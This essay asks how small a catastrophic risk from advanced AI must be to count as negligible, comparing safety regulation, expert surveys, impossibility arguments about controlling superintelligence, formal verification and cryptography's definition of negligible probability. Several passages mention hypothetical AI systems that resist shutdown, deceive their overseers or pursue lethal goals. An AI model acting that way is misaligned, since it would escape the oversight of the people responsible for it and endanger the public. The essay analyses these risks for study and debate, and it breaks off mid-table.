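# What counts as a negligible risk for advanced AI: certainty, cryptographic definitions and regulatory limits

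## How a risk is put into a number

Aircraft designers, nuclear regulators and cryptographers all have to decide how small a chance of failure is small enough. Over the past few years the same question has come up about advanced AI, systems that match or outdo people across most intellectual work. Many researchers think such systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills very many people or permanently removes human control. Others find this far-fetched. Both groups put numbers on the chance and use words like "negligible" and "unacceptable" that sound as if they stood for numbers.

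Suppose a developer says the risk of catastrophe from its new model is negligible, and gives the figure as one in a million. Readers can't judge that figure without knowing whether it applies to each request, each year or the whole life of the model. One in a million per century would satisfy nearly everyone, but one in a million per request would be horrifying for a popular service. Readers also need to know whether the figure covers everything that might go wrong or only the risk this model adds to that from models already on sale, and whether the people who might be hurt are customers or people who have never used the product.

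### What the figure has to specify

*The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992) is still a good introduction to how a risk is expressed as a number. Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published it when it had to explain the subject to the public during a long argument over new reactors. HSE strictly defines a risk as the probability that a stated harm occurs within a stated time, or because of a stated situation. A risk is therefore never a single quantity, because a probability means nothing without the event it refers to and how bad that event would be. Everyday speech often doesn't separate probability from severity. HSE gives the example of a spectator who sees a steeplechaser heading for a high fence and calls it risky, meaning less that the horse will probably hit the fence than that a fall would be nasty. "Negligible"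 is similarly ambiguous, since a developer who uses the word could mean that the harm is very unlikely, or that it is likely but slight.

Some writers prefer to express risk as a single quantity. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, multiplies the probability of a hazard by the value of what is exposed to it and by how vulnerable that thing is. The product helps rank hazards, but it is the same for a certain loss of a million dollars and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a billion, which a sensible person might treat very differently. Benthall's criticism of the AI debate is more useful. The phrase in the title comes from a warning by the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and Benthall asks which outcomes are supposed to be similarly bad to extinction. Until someone answers, any probability attached to the phrase doesn't refer to a definite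 event.

A probability also needs a unit of exposure, such as an hour, a use, a year, a lifetime or a single decision, and it applies to a particular group of people. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding. A national average of 1 in 20 million for the chance of dying in a hang-glider would be meaningless, because nearly everyone in the average does no hang-gliding; among people who did go hang-gliding, the risk was about 1 in 670 a year. An AI catastrophe would affect many people besides those who chose to use the product. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) rated users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's various risks, and gave most of the responsibility for dealing with them to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

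Finally, a figure can be the absolute risk or the increase over the risk that already exists. According to HSE's figures, a British man of 20 had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year, and a man of 60 about 1 in 65. A new hazard that adds 1 in 10,000 raises the younger man's risk by 11% and the older man's by well under 1%. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) puts the expected gain from a 0.1% cut in the risk of extinction at over eight million lives. That is correct if the absolute probability falls by 0.1 percentage points. If a 10% risk fell by 0.1% of itself, the reduction would be 0.01 percentage points, and the expected gain would be about 800,000 lives.

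Added risk is a natural measure for a developer to report, but it can hide how much risk builds up over many releases. If each new model raises the yearly probability of catastrophe by 10 percent relative to the model before it, every release looks harmless compared with its predecessor, yet after 24 releases the probability is nearly ten times its original value.

### The same hazard in different units

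A risk that is tiny per hour can become much larger over years of running or across many machines. Take one chance in a billion of failure per hour, a figure familiar from aircraft certification. A year has 8,760 hours, so a machine that runs continuously has about a 1 in 114,000 chance of failing within a year, and about 1 in 1,400 within 80 years. If a thousand such machines run for a year, the chance that at least one fails is about 1 in 114.

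If each exposure carries a probability *p* of failure, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* exposures is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *n* × *p* is well below 1, this is very nearly equal to *n* × *p*. For larger values, simple multiplication overstates the chance. For example, if a service handles a billion requests a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of a particular failure, multiplication gives 1, which looks like certainty, but the full formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure on any given day.

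Independence is a large assumption here. HSE warns that a back-up component with the same design as the original will have the same design fault, and that even separate teams writing software for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes. A thousand copies of one AI model are identical components. If a flaw appears in all of them under the same conditions, a failure is no more likely than with one copy, but all thousand copies fail together.

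Choosing a different unit can change which of two activities looks safer, or by how much. In HSE's figures from the late 1980s, the risk of death per million kilometres was about 1 in 200 by car and about 1 in 5,000 by scheduled flight, which makes flying 25 times safer per kilometre. If an airliner covers 800 kilometres in an hour and a car covers 50, flying is only about one and a half times safer per hour. HSE also lists the same risk of death, 1 in 25,000, for each case of surgical anaesthesia and each hour of solo rock climbing. Few people have many operations, but someone who climbs for five hours every weekend climbs for 260 hours a year and has a yearly risk of about 1 in 100.

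Risk per decision is an awkward measure for AI. The risk from training or releasing a very capable model may have little to do with how many hours pass afterwards, but such decisions are repeated. A company that accepts a 1% chance of disaster with each release has accepted about an 18% chance over twenty releases, and other companies are releasing models too. HSE met the same difficulty with reactors, where the risk that matters to the country is the combined risk from all the plants.

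Engineers and regulators write small probabilities as powers of ten. Cryptographers use powers of two, because attackers guess keys made of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, or about 10³, changing the exponent of two by ten is about the same as changing the exponent of ten by three.

| Power of two | As odds | Nearest power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | about 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ |
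| 2⁻²⁰ | about 1 in a million | 10⁻⁶ |
| 2⁻³⁰ | about 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁹ |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | about 1 in a trillion | 10⁻¹² |
| 2⁻⁸⁰ | about 1 in a trillion trillion | 10⁻²⁴ |

The yearly figure of 1 in 114,000 is about 2⁻¹⁷ on this scale, and a 10% chance is about 2⁻³. A third notation, used occasionally, is the log odds, the base-ten logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) uses it to compare safety limits from different fields. A 0.9999 chance of safety becomes about 4 and the matching 0.0001 chance of failure becomes about −4, so readers don't have to count nines.

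### One person's risk and everybody's

Individual risk is the probability that a given person dies from a hazard in a given period. Societal risk is the probability that one event kills at least a given number of people. The two can differ greatly. According to HSE, Great Britain had about one fire a year that killed ten or more people, so the societal risk of such a fire was close to a yearly certainty. Each of the roughly 55 million inhabitants had about a 1 in 5 million chance of dying in it.

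Two hazards can have the same individual risk and the same expected number of deaths but differ in societal risk. In a world of eight billion people, for example, one hazard might kill 8,000 people every year, singly and in scattered places, while another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone and otherwise kills no one. Each person's risk of death is one in a million a year in both cases, and the expected number of deaths is 8,000 a year, but hardly anyone would call the two hazards equivalent. HSE observed that people take one large accident more seriously than the same number of separate deaths, partly because a large accident also disrupts society and raises questions about who was accountable.

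If an event would kill everyone, each person's individual risk from it equals the probability that it happens. Estimates of extinction risk can therefore be compared with everyday risks.

### Published estimates for AI

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad kinds of feared catastrophe. People might use very capable AI as a weapon, for instance to make a pathogen or wreck infrastructure, or they might lose control of a system that copies itself and resists shutdown. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the second has drawn attention away from the first. An artificial superintelligence that speeds up science could uncover what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", cheap technologies able to kill most of humanity, even if the system did exactly what its owners wanted. A sceptic who gives catastrophe a tiny probability because rogue machines seem implausible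 has therefore estimated only one of the two risks.

Estimates run from a fraction of 1% to near certainty. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%, as Axios reports. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and put the chance at over 10% within a decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes those words and then restates them as a prediction for 2030, which applies the same probability to less than half the time. Stating a risk per hour can also make it look reassuringly small. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1 in 95 a year, or 1 in 830,000 an hour, though few people expect the danger to be so evenly spread.

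Surveys show how much of the disagreement comes from the event they ask about. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly polls AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at prediction). For LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year span. The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and 1% and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Rapid progress therefore adds eight percentage points to the estimate for 2100, compared with the median expert's 15% for a catastrophe of that size from any cause.

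The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 look far gloomier, giving a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities lead to a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. But the survey's definition of a catastrophe required only a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) led its account with harm that could kill millions, although a $100 billion loss with no deaths would also have met the definition.

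LEAP also has a question closer to that one, about an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of such an event by 2050, and a 25% chance that, if it happens, it happens by 2031. Multiplying the two medians is a rough method, but it gives about a 15% chance by 2031. Much of the apparent twentyfold disagreement between the two panels came from counting different events.

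Estimates of extinction risk from AI vary with who is asked and how the question is worded. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.38%, and AI experts gave it 3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, cites those figures alongside its own October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, where the median for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. One version of the question asked about such an outcome from any AI advance, and 47% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Another version asked only about cases where humans fail to control AI, and 51% gave that at least a 10% chance, even though a narrower event can't be more probable. The difference is small and may be noise. The paper also reports that college graduates'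 estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked, which is roughly the gap between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

Shendruk concludes that such a figure is "a hunch with a percent sign". Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, has said much the same about everyone's estimates. They are right to warn against false precision, but this doesn't support a low number, because "negligible" is also a hunch. The cautious estimates are not small by the standards of everyday risk. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread over the 78 years to 2100, gives every person alive a risk of about 1 in 20,000 a year. HSE put the risk of death by lightning, which people treat as negligible, at 1 in 10 million.

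Some writers say that the developer's number must be zero, and that a system able to end humanity needs a guarantee. Cryptographers, and in places the law, accept a probability so small that everyone may ignore it. Safety regulators often accept a risk that is too large to ignore but small enough to tolerate for the sake of a benefit. HSE distinguished tolerating a risk from neglecting it, because people who tolerate a risk keep watching it and reduce it further when they can.

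## The argument that only certainty is safe enough

The fullest case for demanding a guarantee comes from Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is mostly about what nobody can control or prove, but it contains an argument about safety that goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can fully control or verify a superintelligence, an AI more capable than any person. The best anyone can have is a probability that it will behave.
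2. An uncontrolled superintelligence could do existential harm, meaning that it could wipe out humanity or ruin its future for good.
3. Where the harm is existential, "there is no such thing as partial safety".
4. So an AI that is less than 100% safe isn't safe enough.

The remark about partial safety is true of the outcome, since humanity either survives or doesn't, but the probability of survival can still be higher or lower. Anyone forced to play Russian roulette would much rather have one bullet in a million chambers than one in six, even though death is just as final. Yampolskiy doesn't really deny this, since he ends by saying that people may never make AI 100% safe but can make it safer in proportion to their efforts, "which is a lot better than doing nothing". So he must mean that a smaller risk is better but never acceptable, and that needs a further reason. Perhaps small risks accumulate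 over time until disaster is nearly certain, or perhaps the loss would be so great that no chance of it is small enough to accept.

### What the impossibility results rule out

Yampolskiy supports the claim about control with impossibility results from thirteen fields, ranging from control theory to astronomy. Some of them have little to do with danger. For example, an AI can't comply with the order "Disobey!", because obeying the order would mean disobeying it. This proves that no machine can follow every possible order, but a machine can answer this one with an error message without harming anyone. Another proof says that a person can't foresee every decision of a superintelligence, because that person would then be as clever as it is, which contradicts the definition. Yet a beginner playing a chess champion can be very sure who will win without being able to foresee the champion's moves.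 Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

Losing control is also different from being unsafe. Yampolskiy's example is a baby, who doesn't control its parents but is far better off with them. He thinks humanity would have to choose between being looked after and being free. If a catastrophe includes the permanent loss of human control, as it does here, then permanently giving control to even a kindly AI guardian would be a catastrophe, though very different from extinction.

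Rice's theorem applies more directly to verification. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can examine every other program and correctly report whether it will ever finish running. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, as is the case with never harming a human.

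Alfonseca and colleagues proved that no program can perfectly check whether other programs will do harm, and Yampolskiy uses their proof. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program T, one could build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether T finishes. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T.

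The theorem rules out a single checker that accepts every possible program, always gives an answer and is always right. It allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and a cautious developer could refuse to run any program that gets that answer. It also allows proofs about particular programs, and Yampolskiy accepts that a programmer can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program from its source code. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited time and memory, whereas a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each output and always finishes. Nobody can prove a single output harmless because the network is too large and harm has no precise definition. The theorem applies more to an AI agent that can run indefinitely. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021),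 he points out that someone might watch a program for ten minutes, call it friendly, and die in the eleventh minute.

He also addresses the standard reply that developers choose what they build and don't have to deal with arbitrary programs. He answers that few researchers work on safety. A big machine-learning conference draws 10,000 researchers, and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if the safety researchers were ten times as productive as the rest, he estimates only a 9% chance that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most intellectual work) would be designed with safety in mind, and a 91% chance that humanity would get an "arbitrary" AI.

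But this argument uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice's theorem, which is about tests that must work for all programs. An AI written by careless people is still one particular program, and their carelessness makes a proof harder to find without making it impossible. Conference attendance is also a weak guide to who will build the first AGI.

A weaker version of the claim about control is true. Nobody has a proof that a superintelligence would be safe, and any such proof could contain a mistake. But every bridge design and every long mathematical proof could also contain a mistake, so that possibility can't be what makes AI unacceptable.

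### Small risks over a long time

Yampolskiy holds that every security system eventually fails, and he tells anyone whose system hasn't failed to "just wait longer". The arithmetic behind this is that an event with probability *p* per exposure has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of happening at least once in *n* exposures. If AI had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, the cumulative chance would be about 10% over a century, 63% over 1,000 years and more than 99% over 5,000. For any constant *p* above zero, the cumulative chance approaches 100% as the number of exposures grows.

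The total risk depends heavily on the period considered. A risk of one in a million a year adds up to only 0.1% over 1,000 years, and it doesn't reach 50% for about 693,000 years, more than twice as long as our species has existed. Keeping the total under 1% for 1,000 years requires a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000, which is demanding but still above zero.

The yearly risk needn't be constant either. Let *p*₁ be the risk in the first year, *p*₂ the risk in the second year if humanity survives the first, and so on. The chance of surviving forever is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…. If no single year is certain to be fatal, this product is above zero exactly when the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite. The total risk over all years is never more than this sum. If the risk is 0.001 in the first year and halves every year afterwards, the sum is 0.002, so the total risk is about 0.2%.

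| Yearly risk after a first year at 1 in 1,000 | Total over 1,000 years | Total for all time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 2,000, then 1 in 3,000, then 1 in 4,000, … | 0.75% | 100% |
| Falls by 1% every year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves every year | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A falling yearly risk can still make disaster certain eventually, as the second row shows, because the yearly risks have an infinite sum. But the total risk there doesn't reach 50% until more than 10³⁰⁰ years have passed, after the stars have gone out, so the certainty of eventual failure can matter very little.

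A lot depends on whether the real risk would fall, and how fast. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) doubt that people could keep powerful and hostile AI in check for thousands of years. They expect the lead to alternate between safety and capability, with a dangerous period whenever capability is ahead. If these periods recur forever and each carries at least some fixed risk, the risks add up to infinity and the probability of long-run survival is zero. Avoiding that requires the risk per period to fall quickly enough or the periods to end. The philosophers think commercial pressure works against both, because developers tend to use a safe system as the base for a more powerful one.

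The formula for constant risk also assumes an independent chance of disaster each year, and some of the risk from AI may not be like that. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system has goals that would lead it to kill everyone within ten years, and a 90% chance that it is harmless. The risk from that system is 10% over ten years and still 10% over ten thousand. It averages about 1% a year over the first decade, but it comes from uncertainty about a single fact, which is resolved by the end of that decade. New systems bring new uncertainties, so this limits long-run risk only if later systems resemble the ones that people have already lived with.

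### The perfection barrier

Even if a small enough risk would be acceptable, it may be impossible to achieve. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, call this obstacle the "perfection barrier" and illustrate it with a dartboard. Hitting a bullseye that takes up 10% of the target can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the target, and hitting the inner 10% of the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard again. Causing harm doesn't require such precision, so they expect the ability to cause harm to outpace the ability to prevent it. They add that every safeguard depends at some point on a fallible person, rule or physical switch, which limits its reliability.

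They conclude that imperfect safety work may make things worse. A rock climber who is certain to fall will climb higher and fall further if she is handed chalk when she is four feet up. In the same way, safety measures would delay the first big AI failure (they have in mind one that kills at least 10,000 people) until the systems are more powerful and the failure does more damage. Yampolskiy also thinks that every safeguard will eventually fail, but he wants more safety research.

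The argument works only if the climber is certain, or nearly certain, to fall. If the chalk gave her a good chance of reaching the top, refusing it could be the cruel choice. Cappelen and colleagues know this, and the perfection barrier is one of their main reasons for thinking she won't reach the top.

But the barrier rests on an analogy, and extra safety doesn't always take so much extra effort. Two independent safeguards that each miss one attack in 1,000 will together miss one in a million, for about twice the effort of one. *AI Survival Stories* uses the same kind of calculation. AI destroys humanity only if four protections all fail: AI stops improving, people ban it, its goals leave room for humans, or people manage to oversee it. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%; at 90% each, it is 1 in 10,000. Dung, in *Estimating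 the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, objects that the list may leave out other ways to survive, such as a world of many competing AIs, in which case the method overestimates the risk. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their paper, grant that the method gives an upper limit on the risk but doubt that this limit is far too high.

None of this helps if the safeguards fail together. An AI that can deceive one overseer can probably deceive another with the same training. Experiments are needed to find out how often AI safeguards share weaknesses.

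### Whether any chance of an infinite loss is too much

The case for certainty might rest instead on the size of the loss. If extinction is infinitely bad, any positive probability of it gives an infinite expected loss, which no benefit from AI can offset. But a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance then gives the same expected loss as a one in two chance, so this reasoning provides no ground for preferring the smaller risk. It also rules out forgoing AI, because humanity might then die in a pandemic or an asteroid strike that a capable AI would have helped to stop. The probability of that is also above zero, so every option has an infinite expected loss and is forbidden.

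One repair to the argument is to choose whichever option makes extinction least likely and use other benefits only to break ties. This rule ranks the options, but it no longer requires certainty. People who followed it would build an AI with a 1% chance of killing everyone if the AI cut the risk of extinction from other causes by two percentage points. They would also give up every comfort of modern life to make extinction less likely by one in a trillion trillion, which hardly anyone would accept.

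If the loss is enormous but finite, safety does not require certainty. A one in a trillion chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths. Counting everyone who might live in the future could vastly increase that figure and vastly lower the tolerable probability, but not to zero.

A better defence of the strict view is based on what people may do to one another, not on expected values. A company that builds a superintelligence puts billions of people in danger without asking them, whereas nobody causes an asteroid strike. Not building is always permissible on this view, so the rule doesn't forbid everything. I think this is the most plausible version, but it is still too strict if it permits no risk at all. Almost everything people do puts somebody else at a tiny risk. Driving to the shops might kill a pedestrian, and research on a virus might start a pandemic. Lawmakers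 who put zero-risk rules in statutes had much the same problem.

Even the precautionary principle usually allows risks below some threshold. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, a critic of Cappelen and colleagues, uses a version that tells decision-makers to avoid policies with "a suitable likelihood of a very serious harm". She worries that no single year of AI progress would look dangerous enough to count. Cappelen and colleagues, who like her put the threshold above zero, reply that each year of development makes the riskier years after it more likely, and that a risk which keeps rising will eventually cross the threshold.

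### Pessimists who don't ask for certainty

Some of the people most worried about AI ask for much less than a guarantee. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, Soares (2022) calls an AGI safe if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. Soares, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its pessimism about AI, takes this definition from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. He says the definition involves no certainty or proof, and he doubts that anyone will prove much about such systems.

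Soares uses the 50% figure to mark how hard the problem is, not as a limit on acceptable risk. As a limit it would be monstrous, because a system right at 50% would kill at least 500 million people in expectation. He compares it to a randomised circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time, which engineers can usually improve a great deal. If the errors are independent, running the circuit about 13,500 times and taking the majority answer gives the right answer 99% of the time. He thinks that anyone who gets the risk from a really useful AGI below 50% will likewise have solved most of the problem and can then push the risk far lower. The comparison is loose, because a wrong answer from the circuit does no harm and a deployment that killed a billion people could not be rerun.

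Soares also thinks that demanding perfect safety gives researchers the wrong goal, because a machine too weak to do much is already safe. He wants a machine powerful enough to end the period in which somebody else's AI could destroy the world, and he would accept some risk to get it. He still takes that risk seriously, since he expects humanity to destroy itself on its present course and wants researchers to do less work on making AI more capable. Yampolskiy would set a stricter standard for success. But if both are right that disaster is the likely outcome today, whether the target is a 1% risk or zero hardly affects what anyone should do next.

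### Proofs in place of certainty

Other researchers hope to get close to certainty through mathematical proof. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this approach in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), and Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general scheme in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The scheme has three parts: a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will meet the specification if the model is right. Supporters have suggested DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in permitted places.

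Mathematics can provide absolute guarantees about symbols, such as the perfect secrecy of one kind of cipher. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can extend such guarantees to the physical world in the way these proposals require. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that bugs wouldn't make its software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming errors account for around a fifth of the risk, so flawless software would cut a 50% failure rate to about 40%.

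Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson says that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, you would have to simulate what it does to a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Even with a proof, a buyer would still have to check that their synthesiser matched the one in the proof, down to the wiring. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk on the same proposals, Hatfield-Dodds says the proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He favours verified software but doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

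One reader of Dickson's essay objected that he was attacking a more ambitious proposal than anyone had made. A synthesiser that refuses to make known pathogens doesn't need a simulated body, because a program can compare each order with a list. That is a fair point, but the list leaves out pathogens that nobody has thought of yet, and a very capable AI might design one. Dickson also overstates his case when he says that most supporters of the approach expect failure rates of 0%. The passage he quotes on DNA synthesis promises only that the risk will stay "below a conservatively specified bound", so even people who want proofs accept a tolerable level of risk.

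In a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points but came to a different conclusion. He expected AI to bring both more dangerous adversaries and much better mathematics within a decade, making methods that few engineers now use both necessary and practical. AI systems have since become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check, but Dickson had already allowed that AI would help with the proving. His doubts were about the earlier steps of defining harm, building the model and measuring the world accurately enough to use it.

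## How cryptography defines a negligible probability

One rarely used kind of cipher comes with an absolute guarantee. In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if an enemy who intercepts an encrypted message learns nothing about its contents, even with unlimited time and staff. The probability the enemy assigns to each possible message must be exactly the same after the interception as before it.

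Shannon's smallest example has two messages, "yes" and "no", and two keys. With key A the sender transmits 0 for yes and 1 for no, and with key B the reverse. The sender and receiver toss a coin in advance to choose the key. Suppose the enemy is 90% sure that the answer is yes and then intercepts a 0. Because yes and no would each have produced a 0 half the time, the enemy is still 90% sure.

This enemy can guess "yes" and be right nine times in ten. Perfect secrecy only ensures that intercepting the encrypted message doesn't improve the guess. Cryptographers call such an improvement the attacker's advantage, and most of their guarantees limit this added probability rather than the total probability that the attacker succeeds. Shannon also noted that a purist could object because the enemy still learns that somebody sent a message. He proposed encrypting and sending a blank whenever there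 is nothing to say.

Perfect secrecy needs a very long key. An encrypted message (the ciphertext) reveals nothing only if it could stand for any message, so every message must have some key that turns it into that ciphertext. The same key can't do this for two messages, because the receiver couldn't tell which one was sent, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. A one-gigabyte film needs a one-gigabyte key, which somebody has to deliver secretly beforehand, and the next film needs a new key. Shannon thought this worthwhile for letters between "the highest levels of command", or where only a few messages are possible.

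### Giving up perfection twice

Everyday ciphers use one short key, often 128 bits long, to encrypt a lot of data. Lecture slides from George Mason University describe two attacks that make perfect secrecy impossible for any such cipher. In the first, the attacker decrypts a ciphertext with every possible key. There are fewer keys than possible messages, so some messages never appear among the results, and the attacker can rule them out. In the second, the attacker tries a few keys and guesses if none of them works. This takes almost no time and gives the attacker a tiny but nonzero advantage.

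Nobody can try every possible 128-bit key, since that takes 2¹²⁸ decryptions, but a security guarantee still has to exclude attackers with that much computing power. Anyone can guess a key at random, so the guarantee also has to allow a small probability of success. A designer who wants a short key must make both concessions.

In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) set out to let two people play poker over the telephone, where leaking even a card's colour would spoil the game. Earlier systems encrypted a message with a function that was hard to reverse. Goldwasser and Micali compared this to covering your face with a handkerchief. Strangers can't identify you, but your mother can, and everybody can still see your height and hair colour.

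Their definition covers any yes-or-no fact that would be easy to work out from the message itself. If the fact is true of a proportion *p* of messages, and *p* is at least a half, anyone can guess "true" without seeing the ciphertext and be right with probability *p*. Encryption is secure if no attacker with limited computing time can use the ciphertext to be right with probability *p* + ε, for any ε that isn't negligible. To meet this standard, the sender's computer uses random bits when it encrypts, so that the same message produces a different ciphertext each time. Otherwise anyone could encrypt "yes" with the public key and check whether the result matched the ciphertext. The proof that the system is secure assumes that a certain problem in number theory is hard.

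Rogaway (2004) writes in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* that before 1982, people could gain confidence in a cipher only by watching clever attackers fail to break it. Once they had a definition of success, they could prove things about attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

### What "negligible" means

The formal definition uses a security parameter *n*, often the key length in bits. *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2017) defines a function *f* as negligible if, for every positive number *c*, there is some *n*₀ such that |*f*(*n*)| < 1/*n*ᶜ for all *n* ≥ *n*₀.

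For a function *f* to be negligible, every power *c* must have a point *n*₀ from which *f*(*n*) always stays below 1/*n*ᶜ. For *f*(*n*) = 2⁻ⁿ and *c* = 5, that point is *n* = 23, where 2⁻²³ is about 1 in 8.4 million and 1/23⁵ is about 1 in 6.4 million. A higher power requires a larger *n*₀, but one always exists. A function like 1/*n*¹⁰⁰ is not negligible, because it never falls below 1/*n*¹⁰¹.

The bound must hold at every length beyond *n*₀. Boneh and Shoup give the example of a function that equals 2⁻ⁿ when *n* is odd and 1/*n* when *n* is even. This function isn't negligible, even though it is tiny at half of all key lengths.

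The definition uses polynomials because computer scientists usually call a program efficient if its running time is at most some polynomial in the length of its input. An efficient attacker can therefore make at most polynomially many attempts, say *n*ᵈ. If each attempt succeeds with probability *f*(*n*), the chance that at least one succeeds is at most *n*ᵈ × *f*(*n*). When *f* is negligible, it eventually drops below 1/*n*ᶜ⁺ᵈ for any *c*, so the product drops below 1/*n*ᶜ. An efficient attacker's overall chance of success is therefore still negligible after repeated attempts.

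Repeating an attack helps the attacker when the chance of success isn't negligible. If an attack works with probability 1/*n*³ and the attempts are independent, *n*³ attempts have at least a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and *n*⁴ attempts are close to certain to succeed for a large *n*. People who demand certainty about AI worry about small risks that add up over time. The cryptographic definition deals with the same problem by limiting the number of attempts and requiring the risk to fall faster than that number can grow.

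The definition covers only functions of *n* that the designer can reduce towards zero, so strictly speaking, no fixed positive probability is negligible to a cryptographer. Even a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is not negligible if it doesn't change with *n*, because the designer can't reduce it by choosing a longer key.

### One attacker and all attackers

A cipher has to resist every efficient attacker. There are infinitely many, and each may have a different *n*₀. One attacker's chance of success might stay below 1/*n*⁵ from *n* = 100, and another's only from *n* = 1,000,000. So it isn't obvious that "too small to matter" can describe the cipher as a whole, rather than just each attacker's chance of success.

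In a short note on negligible functions, the cryptographer Mihir Bellare showed that if every attacker's chance of success is negligible, then there is a single negligible function, δ, that every attacker's chance eventually falls below. A cipher can therefore have a level of security that doesn't depend on the attacker.

To construct δ, we first number the attackers, which is possible because each is a program and therefore a finite piece of text. We set δ to 1/*n* from the point where attacker 1's success probability stays below 1/*n*. At a later point, once the probabilities for attackers 1 and 2 both stay below 1/*n*², we switch δ to 1/*n*². We switch to 1/*n*³ once the first three stay below 1/*n*³, and so on. The resulting δ falls faster than any inverse polynomial, and each attacker's success probability is below it from some point on.

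The key length beyond which a negligible probability must be small depends on the attacker. For example, a program could try every key of up to 10,000 bits and give up on longer ones. Its running time on the shorter keys is enormous but has a fixed limit, so the program counts as efficient. It never finds a longer key, so its success probability is a negligible function, even though that probability is 1 at every key length that anybody uses.

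### What happens at 128 bits

The definition is therefore a poor guide to how safe a particular key is. The table below compares some negligible functions with two that aren't negligible. The last column gives the smallest *n* at which each function falls to 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

| Function | Negligible? | Value at *n* = 128 | Reaches 2⁻⁴⁰ at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻ⁿ | Yes | 2⁻¹²⁸ | *n* = 40 |
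| 2 to the power −*n*/2 | Yes | 2⁻⁶⁴ | *n* = 80 |
| *n* to the power −log₂ *n* | Yes | 2⁻⁴⁹ | *n* ≈ 80 |
| 2 to the power −√*n* | Yes | about 1 in 2,500 | *n* = 1,600 |
| *n*⁻⁵ | No | 2⁻³⁵ | *n* = 256 |
| *n*⁻¹⁰⁰ | No | 2⁻⁷⁰⁰ | *n* = 2 |

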